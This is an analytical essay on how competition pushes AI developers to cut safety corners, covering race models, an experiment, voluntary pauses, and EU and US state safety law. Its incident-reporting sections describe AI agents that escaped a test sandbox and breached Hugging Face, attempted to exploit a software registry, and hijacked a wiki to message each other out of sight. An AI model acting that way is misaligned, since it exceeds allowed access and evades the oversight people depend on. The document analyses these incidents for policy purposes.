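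But the same study can support the opposite conclusion. Managers like Peter lacked clear instructions about what they were responsible for, and dissolving the safety team would not provide any. If ten product teams each become responsible for safety and none has to name a person in charge, each may assume that someone else has done the work.

The merger also creates a conflict of interest. aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen, whose main job is to advance OpenAI's research. If a safety tester finds a serious fault three days before a launch, the executive who decides what to do is also responsible for delivering the model. Chen may well choose caution. OpenAI did pause some training in August, within weeks of the merger, but it had just suffered a very public breach.

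Banks partly solve this problem by placing some risk staff among the traders, where they can see what is happening. Regulators also expect banks to have a chief risk officer who is independent of the trading business and can report directly to the board. AI companies could do the same by keeping most safety staff in research and product teams, while giving one senior person outside both the power to delay a release. OpenAI's board committee already has that power, but its members are not on site when a test goes wrong, so they need someone on the staff who can call them without asking the research chief first.

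## How competition rewards speed over safety: models and an experiment

Even a senior safety officer with the power to delay a release might rarely use it, because every delay helps a rival. In most economic models of this problem, competing firms can take more risk than they would if they decided together, but the models differ on whether adding competitors increases that risk.

### Two reasons to take too much risk

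Externalities, the costs that a firm's activity puts on others, can make carelessness profitable. Suppose an AI company could spend $10 million on safeguards that would prevent $100 million of damage from cyberattacks, of which the company would bear only $5 million. Society as a whole would gain $90 million from the safeguards, but the company would lose $5 million, so it would skip them even if it had no competitors.

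Competition can lead a firm to skip safeguards even when they would pay for themselves. Suppose a company would bear $20 million of the damage, so spending $10 million on safeguards makes sense. If the work takes a month, and a rival would use that month to win $30 million of its business, the company is better off without the safeguards. The rival faces the same choice and skips them too. In this race to the bottom, neither gains on the other and both are less safe. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how the two problems combine, as developers rush to deploy because someone else may otherwise get the benefits of being first.

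Frontier developers have particular reason to hurry. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer recovers much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts 15 weeks, a three-week delay to repeat a biology test uses up a fifth of it.

### A race with simple numbers

This race is an invented example, much simpler than the published models. Several firms are developing the same technology, and each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, so a firm at 0.6 beats a single rival at 0.3 two times out of three. The winner's chance of causing a disaster equals its speed, so a winner at 0.6 causes one 60% of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, and the losers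 get nothing.

If a firm chooses speed *s* and its rivals' speeds add up to *R*, its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster:

*s* / (*s* + *R*) × (1 − *s*)

Going faster raises the first part and lowers the second. The firm does best when (1 − 2*s*)(*s* + *R*) = *s*(1 − *s*). If all *n* firms are alike, *R* equals (*n* − 1)*s*, and each firm's speed is (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). Economists call this an equilibrium, because no firm can gain by changing only its own speed. With two firms the speed is one-third, and with five it is four-ninths. A lone firm would go as slowly as possible, since it has nobody to beat.

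Now suppose a safety standard caps speed at 0.1:

| Situation | Speed | Expected payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, no cap | 0.44 each | 0.11 each | 44% |
| Two firms, no cap | 0.33 each | 0.33 each | 33% |
| Two firms, both obey the cap | 0.10 each | 0.45 each | 10% |
| Two firms, only one obeys | 0.10 and 0.23 | 0.27 and 0.54 | 19% |

Both firms earn more under the cap because each still wins half the time and a disaster is much less likely to destroy the prize. A firm might therefore support a strict standard purely out of self-interest, as long as its rival had to follow it too.

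A promise would not be enough, because each firm could do better by cheating. If one firm stays at a speed of 0.1, the other can raise its payoff from 0.45 to 0.54 by speeding up to 0.23. The firm that complied then gets 0.27, less than it earned with no standard. It could raise this to about 0.40 by speeding up to 0.30, but its rival would respond, and both would end up back at 0.33. The standard needs someone to check both firms' speeds and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

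Even if only one firm is careful and slows to 0.1, the risk falls from 33% to 19%, partly because its rival slows down too. A slow opponent is easier to beat, so the rival has less reason to take risks.

A firm can even gain by slowing down a little. If one firm could make a binding public commitment to a speed of 0.28 before its rival chose, the rival would choose about 0.32. Both would earn slightly more than 0.33, and the risk would fall to 30%. If the first firm committed to a speed below about 0.23, it would do worse than in the original race. Self-interest can thus produce some voluntary restraint here, but much less than the cap requires.

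### What the example leaves out

The firms in this race care only about the prize, but a disaster would also hurt outsiders. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a disaster would do 10 in harm to the public. With two unrestrained firms, the expected harm would be 3.3 and the firms' combined expected payoff 0.67. Even under the cap, the expected harm of 1.0 would exceed their combined expected payoff of 0.9. A limit that suits the industry may therefore be far too loose for everyone else, which is a good reason not to let developers set it alone.

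Making the winner pay for a disaster would help. If the winner owed damages equal to the prize, each of the two firms would halve its speed, and the risk would fall to about 17%. But courts cannot collect more than a firm owns, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than that.

The example also ignores the value of getting the technology sooner. In it, nobody loses anything if everyone slows down, so the ideal speed is as close to zero as possible. Real delays could postpone new medicines or cheaper energy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because people alive today will die without better medicine. On that view, even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Bostrom's calculation mainly considers the interests of existing people, and someone who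 gave great weight to future generations would assess the risk differently.

The example makes two other simplifications that matter for standards. Everyone in it knows exactly how dangerous each speed is, but real developers cannot yet measure this well. Its firms can become safer only by slowing down, while real firms can also spend money on safety research.

### Do more competitors mean more danger?

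Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as Polborn (2025) summarises it in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, several teams try to be the first to build advanced AI. Precautions reduce a team's chance of winning, and whether there is a catastrophe depends on the winning team's precautions. The three mainly studied the effects of what the teams know. They found that knowing more about one another's capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

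*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, and the winner is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This matches the result of the invented race.

They also identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, the danger is so great that a firm can expect a net loss from achieving it, yet firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This is one explanation for why executives warn that AI could be disastrous while spending billions of dollars to build it.

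Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer on one side of the cutoff and more dangerous on the other. A government that restricted access to chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous, especially if only a few developers were competing and the restriction left them with less to spend on safety.

In an earlier solo paper, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In that model, two rivals are the worst case and adding more makes the race less reckless, at least when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about winning. In the 2025 paper, every firm brings out a product, and the least cautious firm determines the risk for all. A firm that loosens its safeguards gains some market share but raises the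 danger to itself, and the more rivals it has, the less it gains. In the simplest case, the gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. This ratio is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five.

The disagreement would matter if, for example, five frontier developers merged into two. Under the 2026 model, this would generally be safer, but under the 2025 model it could be more dangerous. Nobody knows which assumption fits AI better. Companies sell competing products today, as in the earlier paper, but a developer whose models could improve themselves might pull so far ahead that it became the only winner.

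Another of Polborn's results is more useful for designing a standard. In the 2025 model, in any stable outcome where firms don't choose at random, all firms have equally loose safeguards, and the firm that most wants to win determines how strict those safeguards can be. A careful firm that tightened its safeguards would lose business without making the world safer, because the risk depends on the least careful firm. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model follows similar reasoning. In this model, a standard would achieve very little if the most reckless developer ignored it, even if most developers obeyed it.

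### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately first. Release reveals for certain whether the product is safe, while a test may miss a fault. A firm that releases first keeps the larger share of the market if its product proves safe, because it has collected users' data and customers find it awkward to switch.

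Some illustrative numbers show how their model can produce a race. Each product has a separate 20% chance of being unsafe, which a perfect test would reveal. In each period, a firm with the market to itself earns 1 from a safe product and loses 5 from an unsafe one. A firm that enters first with a safe product keeps 90% of the market when the other joins. Over two periods, each firm can expect to earn 0.48 if both wait and test. If only one rushes to release without testing, it can expect 0.54 and the other 0.22. If both rush, each can expect 0.38. Each firm does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush. They then earn less than if both had waited, and they expose the public to the risk of unsafe products that a test would have stopped.

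In the model, firms can also wait too long when tests are poor and their products are very similar. One firm's release then shows whether the other's product is likely to be safe, so each would rather let its rival take the risk. Sometimes neither releases early, even though the two would earn more in total if both did. As the chance of a fault rises from a low level, the firms first rush, then wait too long, and finally reach a point where early release makes no sense for anyone. Choi and colleagues also identify a race driven by fear of missing out, in which each firm would happily wait if it were sure the other would too.

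Choi and colleagues propose that a firm should be liable for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If a safe product earned its maker $1 billion and gave customers another $3 billion of value, the maker would receive a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the damage from a disaster. Making it pay for all the damage would discourage some worthwhile products. But this rule corrects only the externality, and competing firms could still release too early. They therefore think direct regulation may be necessary, and cite the EU's AI Act as an example.

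*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) finds that a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome for society, while a compulsory delay can backfire. A company that must announce a finished model and then wait 60 days to release it can gain by announcing sooner, before the model is as good as it should be. The paper assumes that quality is fixed at the announcement, so the wait doesn't improve it. Requiring developers to fix faults found during the wait would avoid part of this problem.

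### Why firms find it hard to stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why a joint pause is so difficult.

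In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies. While the risk is low, each firm wants to continue whether or not its rival stops. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race has a limit. Past a certain level of risk, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop may lose ground for months before its rival reacts, so both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection makes stopping more attractive, although each firm would still prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

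The outcome also depends on trust. If a firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, the model predicts that both will race until the disaster happens. If trust is high, they will probably stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and slightly faster detection can do harm by making it more tempting to wait for the other firm.

An external auditor could shorten the delay by confirming within days that a company had halted a training run. But under the White House accord of September 2026, each company's auditor reports to that company's board, so competitors would not find out. Telling rivals that a firm has stopped can slow a race, but Armstrong and his co-authors' result suggests that an auditor should keep the capability of the firm's models private, because disclosing it may speed the race up.

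### An experiment with 338 people

The models assume that firms calculate their interests carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338, mostly in pairs. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish, and their average age was 28.5.

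Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and usually earned them more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

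Only the winner could suffer a setback after the race, which meant losing all earnings from the task. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
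|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. The difference was only 0.03 of the typical spread between people, a measure called Cohen's *d*. In another planned test, the researchers found no evidence that people who took more risks in a separate gambling task chose Unsafe more often.

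They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently from their model. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, with fairly small effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. The comparison is also shaky, because about 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the differences in choices were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

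High risk may have deterred so few people because an occasional Unsafe choice can win the prize at little risk. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback would be only 10%. Real developers may face a similar temptation, since skipping one test could be enough to launch first.

Participants tended to copy their opponents. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Someone who was otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 70% of the time.

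The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence that this affects choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one analysis. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in a similar analysis that left out players' first choices. After a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

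The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the results show associations rather than causes. Every participant had a competitor, so there was no comparison group to show whether competition made people less careful. The experiment also put no outsiders at risk, so it leaves out the externality. It does suggest that one unsafe firm can influence another, which fits the models, but players choosing for a few pounds are in a very different position from a board of directors. Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

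### When Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic has slowed down alone several times, although a simple reading of the models suggests that no frontier developer should. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought this had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI started the race anyway by releasing ChatGPT, much as the models would predict. But Anthropic became one of the leading developers, so moving first was less decisive than some of the models assume.

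In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in AISI's test, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI had paused some of its training that August after the Hugging Face breach. Each company had its own problem to fix, so neither was necessarily responding to the other, although the pauses resemble the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

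The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test, because no incident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not begin until at least January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve the protection of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

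Anthropic's delay would probably have a tiny effect on the whole field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits, presumably because other developers continue and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research goes on. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but even if it were ten times too low, the delay would postpone these capabilities by less than a month or so.

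A repeated delay could do more. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 14-day wait delayed ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

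Anthropic's delay may still have been worthwhile. Six weeks of security work could make its next model harder to steal, even if the field as a whole hardly slows. The delay also shows that a leading company will accept a disadvantage without being forced to, which is evidence against the charge that safety is always an afterthought. But the invented race allowed for a small voluntary slowdown, and six weeks is small. Lifland argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. No company could manage that alone, and the United States could not do it without an agreement with China.

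In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

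The letter supports the models in that people who know the industry describe the same trap. It is weaker evidence of how strong the pressure is, because a company that wants to keep racing can also blame its rivals, and the letter contains no request that any employer slow down before the new tools exist. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest, less cynically, that a firm may honestly want rules that bind everyone because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

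### Can reputation, customers and liability reward safety?

Critics of these models can reply that safety helps a firm compete. A bank will hesitate to buy an AI agent that might leak its customers' records, and a developer with a reputation for care can charge more, recruit idealistic researchers and win government contracts. In the invented race, the only firm to obey the cap would do as well as before if its prize were about 23% larger, and an increase of that size doesn't seem impossible.

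Anthropic's case offers some support for this. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, the company's account of itself as the safe developer strengthens its market position. When Anthropic announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors did not treat the news as a disaster. They may have valued the caution, thought six weeks would make little difference, or liked Amodei's proposal for rules that would slow competitors as well, but one morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

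In other cases, customers did not reward safety, and some were probably attracted by the lack of it. The Grok app gained downloads during the scandal over its sexualised images, and users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of ChatGPT.

The difference may depend on who would be hurt. A customer has good reason to pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop others from using the same model to design a weapon, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Markets can therefore reward reliability and data protection while doing little about the worst dangers, which fall mainly on people who didn't buy the product.

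Liability can help some of those people, since victims can sue a company they have never dealt with. Meta's settlement over child safety shows that the sums can be large enough to change a product. But victims have to prove where the harm came from. If criminals used several AI models to plan an attack, it might be impossible to show which one the attack had depended on, and each developer could reasonably expect to avoid paying.

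## Safety rules in law: the EU, US states and China

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, but a safety law can require tests, safeguards and reports beforehand. The EU, three US states and China all have rules of this kind that apply to frontier developers. The EU's rules are the broadest, the American laws are the closest to what companies already do, and China's rules include a numerical test for chatbots. None of them sets a common limit on catastrophic risk.

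### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for the high-risk systems that its harmonised standards will cover. The rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

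Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and any others designated by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

The Act says little about how to carry out these duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and asks a developer to take these steps:

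1. **Write a safety framework:** The developer defines levels of risk and explains which it will accept.
2. **Assess each model:** It examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
3. **Bring in outside evaluators:** It may skip this step if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts.
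4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable:** If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. **Report to the AI Office:** The office receives the framework and a report on each model, with the reasons for releasing it.
6. **Report serious incidents:** The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

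CSIS reports a heated argument over the third step. Companies said it went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The developer still chooses its own levels of acceptable risk, as in a voluntary framework. But under the code it must justify that choice to a regulator, which can ask for evidence, run its own tests on the model and order changes.

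Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. Microsoft signed too. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

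A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in some other way. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google, but has to explain more about how it meets them.

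The code's main reporting duties are to the regulator, so the public sees only part of what companies report. Mistral signed the code, but the Future of Life Institute's index found in July 2026 that the company had published no safety framework. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office privately.

### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office can now request documents, access models, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

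The office prefers to begin with informal talks and use its formal powers when these fail, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall is the Act's strongest measure, and the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

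Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

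The Commission appears to have fined nobody under these rules by early December, which isn't surprising after four months. It sent its first requests within three weeks. Its small staff is a more lasting concern. The Next Web puts the unit that enforces the rules on models at 36 people, while a study cited by Lawfare recommends at least 160 by 2030. A small team can read companies' reports but will struggle to repeat the tests behind them.

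### Three state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, so California, New York and Illinois have written their own. These laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | The same two figures | Same general template |
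| Disclosures | Safety framework and reports on new models | Much the same | Much the same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days in CSIS's comparison, though press reports say 72 hours. 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside audits | Not required, but developers must say whether they used outside evaluators | Not required, with a similar disclosure | Every year from 2028 |
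| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws make a company's own promises enforceable. A state attorney general can sue a developer that releases a model without the safeguards its own framework requires, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the laws also let a company promise less, as Anthropic's thin compliance document for California suggests.

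Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the laws cover. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, in which only three models exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more fell between the EU's threshold and the American one. Anthropic had no model above the American threshold in these estimates, but it published a document to comply with California's law. The estimates probably miss some models, since companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

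The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. The EU's maximum fine would cost it 11 days of revenue. An American penalty would hurt mainly through bad publicity and because it could provide evidence for other lawsuits.

Illinois adds the most important check, a yearly outside audit of each large developer's compliance. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so private citizens cannot sue under it (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

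### Could three states set a national standard?

OpenAI thinks these laws could add up to a national standard without an act of Congress. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism". He argues that if enough states pass matching laws, developers will in practice face one set of rules, which Congress can later adopt. He lists the essential elements as published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits.

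The argument has some force because a large developer can hardly avoid all three states, which lawmakers estimate account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few companies would write one safety policy for Illinois and a weaker one for Ohio. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly describes the three laws as essentially a national framework.

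But the laws standardise the documents more than the level of safety. As with ISO/IEC 42001, each company sets its own limits, so a strict developer and a lax one could both publish their frameworks, follow them and pass an Illinois audit.

Lehane also warns states against "policy creep" and highly technical reviews. He has good reason to, since few states could test whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI would also benefit if every state stopped at the requirements the company already supports.

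According to CSIS's history of these bills, modest ones that resembled industry practice became law while stronger ones failed, which suggests that companies have had a strong influence. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models and might miss dangerous small ones. An early version of New York's bill would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk, but the final text dropped the ban. California's legislators added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

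These changes had other causes besides industry opposition. CSIS points out that many of the same experts, campaigners and companies worked on the European and American rules, so some of the similarity came from shared ideas. Legislators may also have chosen weaker laws because stronger ones would not pass. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told KQED that SB 53 was meant to be meaningful and also something the governor would sign.

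Illinois's audit requirement shows that a stronger rule can pass when companies accept it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state's House unanimously and its Senate with five votes against, according to the Daily Herald. Nobody has yet passed a requirement that the leading companies firmly opposed, such as a ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous.

### What the July breach exposed

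The Hugging Face breach looked like exactly the kind of event that California would want to hear about. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which New York and Illinois define in the same way. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
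- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met the definition of deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think it is unclear whether it did. The models got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available method without trying to hide anything. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. A materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove, because the damage was limited. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the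 breach as outside the law.

OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. California's reporting duty, had it applied, would have required the company to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public, within 15 days. The report could have contained little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want companies to answer harder questions in their reports, including whether they had seen similar incidents before, as OpenAI had in May and June.

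The definition leaves an even larger gap for stolen models. If spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, by which time the report would be of little use as a warning.

SB 53 does cover unreleased models in one way, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a problem before it causes harm. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to make their assessments less thorough if the law sets no minimum standard for them.

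The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. By 31 July both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents, according to Foo (2026). Companies can report without admitting fault, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, which removes one reason to stay silent.

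Lawyers disagree over whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Two models took part, and OpenAI described only the more capable one as "pre-release", which may help the Commission.

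The dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers models used inside a company began before the breach. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering them, along with the objections to those readings. The Commission could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing its own interpretation, although a court might later disagree.

Another incident suggests that OpenAI reads its duty to report incidents narrowly. Independent researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company never filed a formal report on the incident, though the AI Office knew about it.

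In the other case, agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report this either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed that it had received a report. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires companies to report "without undue delay", so whether OpenAI complied may depend on the date.

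Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, brought both incidents to public attention. A better law would require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment or someone steals its weights, even if no one is hurt. It would also require developers to monitor their internal models so that they detect the incidents they have to report.

### The fight over a federal law

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy instead of many state ones. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with laws he considers too onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would override state laws.

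The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed in June. It contains much of what the state laws require and would block states from regulating AI development for three years. CSIS treats the draft as a sign that Washington is moving towards the states' approach.

A single federal law would give developers one set of deadlines and could draw on federal agencies' classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which no state can match. The danger is that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system is ready. Khan found that OpenAI's federal blueprint, published two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft, would override state laws but relied on tests, definitions and auditors that did not yet exist. If Congress cancelled the state laws in 2027 and the federal tests were ready in 2029, the country would have neither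 for two years. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system worked.

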